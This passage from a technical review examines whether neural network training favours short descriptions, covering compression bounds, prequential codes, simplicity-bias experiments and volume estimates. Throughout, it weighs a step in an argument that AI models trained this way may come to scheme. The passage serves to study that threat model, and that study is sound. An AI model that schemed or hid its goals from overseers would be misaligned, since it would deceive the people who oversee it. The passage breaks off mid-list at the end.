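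A second argument is that rounding the trained weights does little harm in directions where the loss is nearly flat. If only a small share of directions are steep, and that share shrinks as models grow, the rounding error should shrink too. The researchers found that steepness falls off quickly from one direction to the next in the models they examined, but the rounding method their proof needs is too slow to run.

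The evidence for the shrinking gap was incomplete in 2025. For the Pythia models, the prequential estimate was larger than the 4-bit size, and the fitted curves cross only at 20 to 30 billion weights. The subtraction also gives only an estimate of description length, not a valid upper limit. The researchers acknowledge that they assume the shape of the loss curve and don't explain why models absorb information so slowly.

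### Coding the lessons instead of the weights

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the estimate with a valid code. A prequential code is a wasteful description of a model because it specifies every training token exactly, including the unpredictable details from which the model learns nothing. A requential code describes only how the training data differ from what the model would have produced.

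The method uses two models. The teacher trains on real text in the usual way. The student, the model to be compressed, trains on text it generates itself. At each step the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. The encoder picks one so that the choice is distributed like a sample from the teacher, and sends only that batch's number. The student and the receiver's copy of it then both train on that batch.

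If teacher and student make the same predictions, the first candidate will do and the message is only a few bits long. If they differ by a KL divergence of 10 bits, the encoder has to search about 1,000 candidates, and the number of the chosen one takes about 10 bits. The student's description length is therefore approximately the sum of the divergences over training:

$$L\approx\sum_t\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)$$

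where $Q_t$ is the teacher and $P_t$ the student at step t. Neither the number of weights nor the unpredictability of the text enters the formula directly.

For models trained at 20 tokens per weight, Qiu and colleagues report a description length of around 1 bit per weight, which falls further as models grow. The resulting bounds improve with scale and are tighter than those from 4-bit rounding, even if we generously assume that rounding does not make the model worse. Among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter total descriptions, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. This supports the claim that larger models can have shorter descriptions much better than the small differences between the SubLoRA bounds do.

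They also compared models trained on 5 billion tokens of different kinds of data. Models trained on random strings or simple repeating strings had very short descriptions, those trained on images had longer ones, and those trained on text had the longest. Like the shuffled-label result for image classifiers, this confirms that the method measures learned structure. It also indicates that human text contains a lot for a model to learn.

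However, the code describes the student, which only approximates a model trained directly on real text. Finding the right candidates would take exponentially long, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the code's length without producing the code. This is enough for the theorem, which only requires that a short code exists. Recovering the model from the code also takes about as much computation as training it, so a prior that favoured fast programs would give this short but very slow program much less weight.

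### Descriptions that start from a trained model

Developers usually adapt an existing model instead of training a new one. A bound can then count only the changes to that model, as in transfer learning for image classifiers. Lotfi and colleagues computed such bounds in 2023 for two yes-or-no tasks, using SubLoRA with 30,000 trainable parameters. Random guessing gives 50% error on both tasks. For recognising duplicate questions, the error bound was 35.3% when training started from a pretrained GPT-2 and 71.7% when it started from random weights. For judging whether sentences are grammatical, the bounds were 38.9% and 53.4%.

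*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) keeps the model's weights fixed and treats the prompt as the hypothesis. Even then, a poor prior can make the bound vacuous. If every sequence of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is equally likely, a prompt takes 780 bits to encode, and with 100 examples the penalty on the error rate is over 160 percentage points. The paper therefore uses more informative priors over prompts.

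*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead counts concepts. It bounds the loss of a simplified model that uses a pool of at most P out of m concepts, then adds the measured difference in loss between that model and the original. The bound replaces compressed size with the logarithm of the number of possible pools, which is at most P ln(em/P). Choosing 1,000 concepts from 100,000 takes about 8,100 bits, or 1 KB, not including the information needed to define the concepts.

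In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) gave the first informative bounds for large models trained by reinforcement learning. They studied training in which a program checks each answer and the model learns to give correct ones more often. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and used between 439,000 and 2.5 million problems in each of four subjects: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

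This kind of training poses an extra difficulty because the model picks tokens at random and may answer the same question differently each time. Zhu and colleagues treat the random draws as a separate input that doesn't depend on the model. Each hypothesis then produces one answer for a given question and set of draws, so the usual proof applies.

They first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with an ordinary LoRA. They then trained a student to imitate it by adjusting only 16 numbers per weight matrix, and rounded those numbers to five levels. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. In three of the subjects, the penalty for description length was 7 to 8 points. By their formula, that corresponds to 5,000 to 7,000 bits, so less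 than 1 KB describes what the student learned.

That figure leaves out the 4 billion weights of Qwen3.5-4B, which would take up gigabytes. The bound also requires the original model to be independent of the problems used to compute it, because the model is part of the prior. Zhu and colleagues drew many of the problems from public collections. If Qwen's developers trained the model on some of them, the guarantee does not strictly hold.

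## Whether compressible networks show that training minimises description length

Step 3 of the argument about scheming infers from the compressed sizes of trained networks that training approximately minimises description length. The inference runs together three claims:

- Existence: some network with a short code fits the data tolerably well.
- Ordinary training finds short codes: a network trained in the usual way, with nothing to encourage compression, has a short code too.
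- Selection by length: among networks that fit the data equally well, training picks the shortest, or picks each one with probability proportional to $2^{-K(h)}$.

The compression bounds show that compressible networks exist, since each bound comes with an example. But the argument about scheming involves two goals that fit the training data equally well, and the prediction that the network will end up with the one that has the shorter description requires training to select for short descriptions, which the bounds don't show.

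The claim that training selects networks by description length is a strong one. If probability is proportional to $2^{-K(h)}$, a network whose description is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely, and nobody knows the Kolmogorov complexity of a trained network to within even a thousand bits. Sampling in this way also wouldn't always return the shortest network. If a billion networks were each 20 bits longer than the shortest, their combined probability would be about a thousand times that of the shortest.

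### The case that large networks prefer compressible solutions

Wilson argues that large networks combine flexibility with a soft inductive bias, a preference among hypotheses that rules none out. A convolutional network has a hard bias, because its architecture makes it apply the same filters at every position in an image. Transformers don't have this constraint, but Wilson cites 2023 work by Nate Gruver and colleagues, who found that trained vision transformers can respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks do. One rule for all positions is shorter than a separate rule for each, so ordinary training seems to have led to a shorter description that the architecture didn't require.

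His explanation starts from how sharply the loss curves around a trained network. If λᵢ is the curvature in the i-th direction and α is a fixed positive number, the effective dimensionality is

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}$$

A direction with high curvature adds nearly 1 to the sum, and a flat one adds almost nothing. With α = 1 and curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.01, the total is about 1.9, so the data have in effect fixed two of the three directions. The value along the third can be almost anything, so a few bits are enough to store it. Wesley Maddox and colleagues found in 2020 that large networks had a lower effective dimensionality after training than small ones.

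In Wilson's interpretation, extra weights greatly increase the volume of flat solutions, so training is more likely to find one. Larger regions also have shorter codes, because by the bits-back argument, a region that holds a fraction $2^{-L}$ of the prior's probability takes L bits to specify. He adds that the noise in SGD is not essential, since full-batch training can give similar accuracy on new data, as can even drawing weights at random until the loss is low.

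This is a plausible case that ordinary training finds compressible networks, but parts of it are overstated. Wilson writes that larger models take less memory to store after training than smaller ones, but in the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10, compressed size rose slowly as networks got wider. The requential codes of 2026 support this claim better, because larger language models had shorter codes than smaller ones with the same loss. Wilson also cites the 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 to show how tight the bounds can be. That figure comes from a data-dependent prior, which already contains the trained network, so it doesn't measure how many bits the network takes up.

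A bound holds whether or not training used its prior, so the bounds can't show that training is biased towards compressible networks. Wilson's evidence for that bias has to come from elsewhere, such as the measurements of curvature. He calls it "a fascinating open question" why larger models should have a stronger compression bias.

A soft preference also need not be for short programs. It can be for small weights, as in one of Wilson's examples, linear regression with more weights than data points. Infinitely many settings fit the data perfectly, and the standard method returns the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. If the data require only that $w_1+w_2=1$, gradient descent starting from zero sets each weight to ½. It never reaches $w_1=1$, $w_2=0$, which ignores the second input, fits just as well and is no harder to write down.

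### Networks trained to be compressible

The shortest codes come from networks that Lotfi and colleagues trained within a random subspace, so these results don't show what unrestricted training would find. The restriction also raised the loss of GPT-2 small by more than 6 bits per token.

A defender of step 3 can reply that training in a random subspace succeeds only if good weight settings are plentiful, and that ordinary training moves through the same weight space.

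The reply is sound but limited. It shows that an ordinary network probably sits in a large region of good parameter settings, and large regions have short descriptions. Dziugaite and Roy's figure of 7,400 bits is the description length of such a region around a network trained with SGD.

But a region can have a short description even if most networks in it don't. Most of them have patternless digits wherever precision doesn't affect the training loss, and bits-back coding leaves those digits out of the count. This is legitimate for bounding the average error rate of networks in the region, but less satisfactory for predicting what one particular network does on unusual inputs, where the uncounted digits may make a difference.

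### Upper limits cannot be ranked

A network's compressed size is an upper bound on K(h), given the architecture and the random seed. An upper bound is enough to show that a network has a short code, since finding a shorter program would only strengthen that claim. But showing that training selects networks by description length requires comparing the complexities of different networks. If one network compresses to 3,000 bits and another to 7,000, the second may still have the shorter program.

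The smallest sizes also come from a code that depends on one random subspace and one random starting point. With another seed, the same function might have no code of comparable length. Training's success within this subspace therefore tells us about a code over weights, and we can't simply treat "few coordinates" as equivalent to "short program".

Lotfi and colleagues also do not claim that a network that generalises must have a short code. Step 3 relies on that implication, because it is an inference from good performance to a preference for short codes.

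### A guarantee that does not use compression

It would be harder to argue that networks generalise because they are compressible if unmodified networks had informative guarantees that did not involve their size. Khoat Than and Dat Phan report such guarantees in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and count the training images in each. The bound is the network's training error plus a penalty calculated from these counts. They apply it to 30 ImageNet classifiers with up to 645 million weights. The bounds on the error rate range from 40% to 56% with randomly placed regions, and from 30% to 46% with regions fitted to separate validation images.

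The penalty does not depend on the network. With randomly placed regions, the bound exceeds the training error by 36.65 percentage points for all 30 classifiers. A lookup table that stores the 1.28 million training images with their labels and gives a wrong answer to every other image would get the same penalty. Its training error is zero, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 36.65% on new images, although the true rate is practically 100%.

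The theorem therefore can't hold for a model that depends on the training sample, although Than and Phan state it for such models. The proof goes wrong where it holds the trained model fixed and then treats the training images as fresh independent draws. Once we know the trained model, the images are no longer fresh. If the model is the lookup table, for example, they are exactly the images it gets right. Treating them as fresh would be valid for a model chosen without the sample, but then Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about 0.1 points with the same number of images.

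Than and Phan also report a correlation of 0.986, across six classifiers, between test error and a measure of how well a model's errors line up with the data distribution. They calculate this measure from the classifiers' errors on the validation images. It is in effect a reweighted error rate on held-out data, so it should closely match test error.

Their bound is therefore no evidence against compression as an explanation. However, they did not need a new theorem to make their point. An ordinary test on held-out images can show that a network generalises without measuring its size, and a network that passes might have a very long code.

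### What rounding reveals about ordinary language models

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) tested ordinary networks by rounding their weights after training and measuring how much the loss rose. At every model size, the loss rose more when the model had been trained on more data, and with enough data, further training could make the rounded model worse. One might expect the opposite trend if training kept descriptions short. With the amount of data held fixed, the loss rose less in larger models. The paper's intuition is that a model trained on more data stores more information in its weights, which leaves less room for error.

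This seems to count against the idea that ordinary networks have very short codes, but it's compatible with minimising description length. MDL adds the bits for the hypothesis to the bits for the data, so a larger dataset justifies a longer hypothesis. A learner that followed MDL exactly would also store more as it saw more text.

Later experiments cast doubt on the intuition itself. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) describes a transformer with 160 million weights trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The researchers copied the model at several points and finished training each copy by lowering the learning rate, the size of each step. The copies had seen between 12 and 82 billion tokens, but rounding their weights to 4 bits damaged them all by about the same amount. The damage rose as the learning rate fell, regardless of how long training had lasted.

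The same study rounded the weights of successive versions of SmolLM3, an open language model, to 3 bits. Rounding did less damage after the model was trained on longer contexts, and much more after a later stage of training. The final model, which averages the weights of two earlier versions, was damaged less than either. Rounding damage therefore depends heavily on how training ended, which makes it a poor measure of how much a model has learned and an even worse measure of the length of the shortest program that reproduces it.

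### How many bits a network can hold

Compressing a network gives only an upper limit on its description length, but researchers can get a lower limit in one case, when the network has memorised random data. Random data are incompressible, so a network that can reproduce a million random bits cannot itself be compressed to much less than a million bits.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of GPT-style models by training them on increasing amounts of random data. They calculated how many bits each model had stored from how much it shortened the code for the data. The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model the size of GPT-2 small would hold about 56 MB of random data.

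The figure depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li obtained from invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 from repeating the measurement with random labels on another family of transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0 for a small set of weights added to the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. It describes its estimates as lower bounds because the training runs were short and the measure ignores sequences that the adapter learned only in part.

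In all these experiments, ordinary training fills a network with patternless content when the data contain it. A network filled with such content has no short code, so ordinary training doesn't always produce a network that has one. Nobody can derive a similar lower limit on code length for a model trained on real text, because nobody knows how much of the text is patternless.

This evidence is consistent with selection by length, at least as step 3 describes it, because step 3 compares only hypotheses that fit the data, and every hypothesis that fits random data is long. Another finding by Morris and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that training minimises description length. They also trained models on datasets of increasing size and found that the models memorise until their capacity is full. Only then do the models begin to generalise, and the amount they store about individual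 examples falls.

The MDL principle minimises total description length, which memorising a patternless detail does not reduce. Storing 50 bits of such detail shortens the encoding of the data by 50 bits but makes the hypothesis 50 bits longer. The training loss counts only the bits needed to encode the data given the hypothesis, so it falls by the full 50 bits. If ordinary training also implicitly penalises long hypotheses, the penalty is evidently too weak to prevent memorisation when the network has spare capacity.

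*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares ordinary training with explicit minimisation of description length, using a small network with three hidden layers. Ordinary SGD could fit the network to MNIST digits with random labels. Blier and Ollivier then trained it to minimise the KL divergence between a distribution over weights and a fixed prior, plus the bits needed to encode the labels. The network then guessed uniformly, and its weights contained no information about the labels. With the true labels, information in the weights made up about half the total description length.

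So on random labels, minimising description length and minimising the training loss lead to opposite results. A defender of step 3 can then only make the narrower claim that, among networks with a low loss, training favours those with shorter descriptions. The experiment doesn't test this claim, because it compares a network that fits the labels with one that doesn't.

### Codes that send no weights

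For ordinary networks with high accuracy, the shortest codes are prequential. In Blier and Ollivier's version, the receiver already has the training images, and the sender encodes only the labels, block by block. The network can use dropout, data augmentation and the other usual training methods, because the sender never encodes its weights.

The table shows how many thousands of bits several codes use to encode the labels, including the bits that describe the network. Entries marked "over" leave out the bits for correcting the network's mistakes.

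| Code | MNIST | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of labels | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Standard network compression | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Explicit minimisation | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

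When Blier and Ollivier wrote, networks compressed with engineers' methods still took more bits than a plain list of the labels. Training with an explicit description length in the objective gave a shorter code but much worse accuracy on CIFAR-10. The prequential code was the shortest on both datasets, and the networks trained with it were the most accurate. Blier and Ollivier were surprised that a method designed to minimise code length did so much worse than ordinary training with the prequential code. One possible cause they suggest is that the method searches too narrow a family of distributions, but they leave the question open.

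Since the receiver ends up with the trained network as well as the labels, the 45,300 bits describe an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 93% accuracy. This is the best evidence for the claim that ordinary training finds networks with short codes, and it didn't require restricting the network.

But the code assumes that the receiver already has the training procedure and the images, which for CIFAR-10 come to about 150 MB. Under the same assumption, a network that had memorised random labels would also have a fairly short description, because the receiver could recreate it by training on the 166,000 bits of labels. Stored at 32 bits per weight, a network like the one in the second row of the table takes up 428 million bits, so even a pure memoriser of that size would be compressible by a factor of more than 2,500. Any reproducible training procedure would allow this compression, regardless of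 which networks it tends to produce.

The remaining difference, between 166,000 bits and 45,300, comes from good predictions. Blier and Ollivier attribute the code's efficiency to the network generalising at each stage. Even a classifier that stores the whole training set and copies the label of the nearest image would have a short prequential code on any task where it predicted well. So a short prequential code shows that a learner's inductive bias suits the data, but it can't show that the bias is a preference for short programs.

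### Prequential regret

The estimate of the information in the Pythia models was a subtraction, and the same subtraction works for an image classifier:

$$R=L_{\text{preq}}-\hat L$$

Here $L_{\text{preq}}$ is the length of the prequential code for the labels, and $\hat L$ is the number of bits the same labels take once the final network is known. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call R the prequential regret. They calculated it for 540 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, varying the depth, batch size, dropout and other settings. On CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in error rate. For an earlier estimate of the information in the weights, the correlations were only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for error rate. The regret's correlations on CIFAR-100 were also above 0.9.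 Three of those networks had a negative regret, which cannot be a description length, and all three fit their training data badly.

These correlations are less informative than they look. $L_{\text{preq}}$ is a running total of losses on new data, because the loss on each block of labels is measured before the network trains on it. Subtracting the final training loss gives something close to a generalization gap summed over different amounts of training, which we should expect to correlate with the gap at the end of training.

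Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee from the regret, for a fixed test set rather than for new data in general. It is vacuous, because even with a regret of zero, their formulas for deterministic and for random training permit an error on every test image. Their proof needs a prior that doesn't depend on which examples were used for training, so the description has to include a list of those examples, which takes about 39,000 bits for 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. A classifier that comes with such a list could be right on the training images and wrong on all the others, and no bound that covers such classifiers can rule this out.

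Their more interesting theorem relates the regret to a description length for the weights. Writing X for the training images, Y for their labels and θ for the trained weights, they prove that on average

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\;\ge\;H(\theta\,|\,X)-H(\theta\,|\,X,Y)$$

The entropy H is the average number of bits needed to describe θ given the variables after the conditioning bar. The second entropy counts the bits due to randomness in training, which bits-back coding recovers. The proof assumes that the trained network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as they have given θ. Yang and colleagues say they can't verify this assumption directly.

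The entropies are defined relative to the training algorithm's own distribution, so the more often the algorithm produces a set of weights from these images, the shorter the description of those weights. This is again the trivial sense of simplicity, in which "short" means "likely to come out of training". An algorithm that ignored its data and always returned the same network of a million patternless weights would give that network a description length of zero.

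Clean labels have a similar effect. The theorem holds the images fixed and varies only the labels and the algorithm's randomness. If every image has just one possible label, only the randomness varies, and the right-hand side is zero for any network. In general, the right-hand side can't exceed the uncertainty in the labels given the images, which is small for photographs that people can label reliably.

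Under this definition, every training algorithm favours weights with short descriptions, even one that favours long programs. Testing whether training selects weights by description length requires a measure of complexity defined without reference to the training algorithm, and a count of how often training produces simple and complex functions that fit the same data.

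## Which functions training prefers

In very small networks, researchers can count directly how often simple and complex functions appear. For larger networks, they rely on indirect measures, such as how much of the space of possible weights gives a network that behaves like the trained one.

### Networks with random weights

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. The inputs have $2^7=128$ combinations, so a string of 128 binary digits, one output per combination in a fixed order, describes everything the network does. There are $2^{128}\approx3\times10^{38}$ such strings, and the network can produce almost all of them with suitable weights.

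They drew all of this network's weights at random, without training it, recorded the resulting string, and repeated this up to ten billion times. The share of draws that give a function f is an estimate of P(f), the prior over functions determined jointly by the architecture and the distribution of starting weights.

Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The frequencies fit Zipf's law, with the r-th most common function having a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common function should account for about 1% of all draws.

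Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, based on the same idea as common file compressors. It goes through the 128 digits in order and counts the new patterns. A string of zeros contains very few, while a record of coin tosses contains many. Every function that came up often had low complexity by this measure. A function's probability was also related to the size of the smallest logical formula for it.

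Ten billion draws can't measure probabilities much below one in ten billion, but Zipf's law implies a range of 39 orders of magnitude, so most of that range is extrapolated. In a larger test, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They estimated the complexity of each labelling by its critical sample ratio, which is roughly the share of images that lie close to a boundary between predicted classes. More probable labellings were again simpler.

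### Why common functions are simple

The experiment was inspired by a general result about systems that turn inputs into outputs. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived an upper limit on the probability that a random input produces the output x. In the notation of Valle Pérez and colleagues, it is

$$P(x)\;\le\;2^{-a\tilde K(x)+b}$$

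Here $\tilde K(x)$ is a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, such as the Lempel–Ziv measure. The constants a and b depend on the system but not on x. The bias exponent, a, sets how steeply the limit falls with each extra bit of $\tilde K(x)$. For a neural network, the random input is a setting of the weights and the output is the function it computes.

The reasoning relies on the correspondence between probabilities and code lengths. A program that contains the rule g from inputs to outputs, and the size n of the input space, can run through every input and count how often each output occurs. It can then give each output a codeword of about $\log_2(1/P(x))$ bits. That codeword and the program together describe x, so

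$$K(x)\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)}+K(g)+K(n)+\text{constant}$$

If the rule is simple, the extra terms are small, and P(x) can't be much larger than $2^{-K(x)}$. A network architecture is a simple rule in this sense even if it has billions of weights, because a short program can describe how the weights are connected.

The result only sets an upper limit on a function's probability. The limit is lower for more complex functions, but a simple function may still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) found that outputs far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are simple, so these outputs have little probability in total, and a random draw usually gives an output near the limit. But the argument about scheming compares two particular goals, and even if we knew which had the shorter description, we couldn't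 tell from the limit which was more probable.

Researchers can often estimate a and b from a small sample, according to *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025). The paper lists RNA shapes and models of financial markets among the systems that show this bias. The value of a depends on the scale of the complexity measure, since doubling every complexity score would halve it. The value measured with Lempel–Ziv complexity may therefore differ from the value for shortest programs.

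### Whether gradient descent follows the same odds

Nobody trains a network by drawing weights at random until one setting fits the data. If someone did, the probability of ending with a function f that fits the training set S would be

$$P_B(f\,|\,S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Dividing by P(S) doesn't change the odds between them. If f is a thousand times as probable as g under random weights, and both fit the data, f remains a thousand times as probable. Step 3 of the argument about scheming needs a preference of this kind.

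In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether gradient descent finds each function with the same probability as Bayesian sampling. For each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks on a two-class task, starting from different random weights and stopping each network when it labelled every training example correctly. They identified the function each network had learned by its labels on a fixed test set, then counted how often each function appeared.

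Mingard and colleagues estimated the random-weights probabilities with Gaussian processes, which are formulas for networks with infinitely wide layers. They tested several architectures on data that included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. The estimates closely matched the probabilities of SGD and four of its variants finding the same functions. Among functions that fit the training data, the random-weights probability varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD nearly always found one of the tiny fraction with the highest values. They concluded that inductive bias comes mainly from how weights map to functions, not from SGD.

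This agreement is good evidence that training preserves a strong preference in the prior. However, a million runs can reveal only functions that SGD finds fairly often, so the agreement between the two rankings covers only the most probable functions. Changing the batch size or the optimiser also produced small but measurable differences. If two functions had nearly equal prior probability, such details might affect which one training finds.

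### Weakening the preference

In the early random-weights experiments, researchers could not change the networks' bias toward simple functions much, so some other property might have explained why the networks generalise. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to change the bias that depends on the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. When this function is tanh, drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution makes the network chaotic and weakens its preference for simple functions.

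They used the same 128-digit functions and the Lempel–Ziv measure, with a network of ten layers of 40 units. The standard deviation of the starting weights, σ, ranged from 1 to 8. For each σ, they estimated the prior from 100 million random networks. For each target function, they then trained networks from 1,000 different starting points on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64.

About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit any given training half, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the test half. When the target was simple, networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than networks with σ = 8. When the target was very complex, both did badly. The function that the σ = 1 networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than it.

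The explanation depends on how many functions there are at each level of complexity. There are roughly $2^K$ functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-aK}$, their combined probability is proportional to

$$2^K\times2^{-aK}=2^{(1-a)K}$$

When a is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. The measured distribution for σ = 1 was indeed nearly flat. When a is 0.9, each 20-bit function is $2^{90}$ times as probable as each 120-bit function, but all the 120-bit functions together are about a thousand times as probable as all the 20-bit ones.

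The networks with σ = 8 were still strongly biased toward simple functions by most standards. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is only $3\times10^{-39}$, so each of the simplest functions had a probability of about $3\times10^{-14}$, and a random draw almost always gave a complex function. Training with a variant of SGD did not compensate for this.

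They also predicted how complex the trained networks would be. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples. They calculated this chance from the most accurate functions at each level. The predictions closely matched the trained networks, although the calculation did not model gradient descent.

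Larger networks behaved similarly. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks with layers of 200 units to perfect accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Widening the distribution of starting weights or adding layers increased errors on new images.

These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the bias and observed the effect. They also show that step 3 overstates the role of training. The preference for simple functions came mainly from the architecture and the starting weights, and gradient descent did not restore it when those were unfavourable.

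None of these experiments measures the bias exponent *a* for a language model. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that the optimiser introduces. How large *a* must be to favour one goal over another depends on how many bits separate them.

### Volume around a trained network

For a network with millions of weights, no one can count how often each function appears. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead estimated how much of weight space behaves like a given trained network. They moved from the trained weights in a straight line in a random direction until the average KL divergence from the original predictions reached 0.01 nats, recorded the distance r, and repeated this for many directions. In n dimensions, the volume of the region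 is proportional to the average of $r^n$.

With millions of dimensions, a few very long directions account for nearly all of that average, and random sampling almost always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore use records that the Adam optimiser already keeps to sample flatter directions more often, then correct for the uneven sampling. They also weight the volume by the distribution of starting weights, so the result is an estimate of the probability that random starting weights would land in the region.

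For Pythia 31M, a small language model, this probability is about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. By the bits-back argument, this means a description length of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. A plain file storing each weight in 32 bits would be shorter. Either the estimated volume is too small or the starting distribution is a poor code for trained weights, so this figure is not a useful estimate of the model's Kolmogorov complexity. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

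Comparisons between networks may still be informative. Scherlis and Belrose compared two CIFAR-10 networks with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by adding a loss term that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. Both fit their training data, but the poisoned network did worse on new images and ended with a smaller volume. For much of training, its volume had been larger than the normal network's. It became smaller at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's performance on new images also began to worsen sharply.

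This agrees with the volume hypothesis, which Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues put forward in 2022. Like Wilson's explanation, it attributes generalization to the large volume of weight space that good solutions occupy. Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest version, in which training selects solutions exactly in proportion to prior probability and fit. They find it more plausible that training chooses between whole regions in this way but not between points within a region. They say their results do not confirm any particular version.

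The poisoned network also had the extra task of getting certain images wrong. Its smaller volume is evidence that extra learned behaviour constrains the weights more, but it isn't a direct test of which network training prefers when two fit equally well. Scherlis and Belrose hope volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming and other hidden behaviour.

### Volume and description length

Singular learning theory describes mathematically how volume relates to description length. Classical results on MDL assume that every setting of the weights gives a different function, but in neural networks many settings can give the same function. Models with this property are called singular, and the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for them.

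Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose expected loss is within ε of the best possible. As ε shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast the volume shrinks. The multiplicity, m, adds a smaller correction, and c is a constant.

In a model with two weights, if the excess loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the good settings form a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$, so λ is 1. If the excess loss is only $w_1^2$, the second weight can take any value, so the good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and λ is ½. Each weight that contributes a squared term to the excess loss adds ½ to λ, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

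Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that a two-part code exists whose length exceeds that of the ideal code for n examples by

$$R_n=\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+\text{a bounded term}$$

The sender and receiver first divide the possible functions into cells, each so small that n examples could hardly distinguish the functions within it. Each cell gets a codeword of length log(V/v), where V is the total volume of weight space and v is the volume belonging to that cell. The sender transmits the codeword for the best cell, followed by the data encoded with that cell's function.

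With a million examples, each unit of λ adds about 20 bits to the first part of the message. A model with 1,000 weights that all matter has λ = 500, so that part takes about 10,000 bits. If redundancy among the weights reduces λ to 50, it takes about 1,000 bits.

Urdshals and colleagues then compared estimates of λ with how far the Pythia models could be compressed before their loss rose by a set amount. They used models with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many points in training. Models with a larger estimated λ were generally less compressible. When the models were compressed by rounding, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

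The theorem assumes a very large number of independent examples and a model that can represent their true source exactly. More importantly for step 3, its code gives short codewords to functions that occupy a large volume of weight space. The theorem connects this volume with compressed size, but doesn't show that either tracks the length of the shortest program.

The two ways of measuring volume also give different results. In Scherlis and Belrose's experiments, volume shrank with the cutoff as if every weight mattered, whereas studies of the learning coefficient find much more redundancy. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from their use of KL divergence instead of training loss, or from weighting by the starting distribution.

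### A shorter rule against a better one

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether description length can predict which of two rules a network learns as its training set grows. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was below five. They modified the images so that up to three clues were available:

- The shape of the digit determines the label, apart from some labels that the researchers flipped at random.
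- The digit is red or green. Each image comes from one of two environments, and red means "five or more" in one and "below five" in the other.
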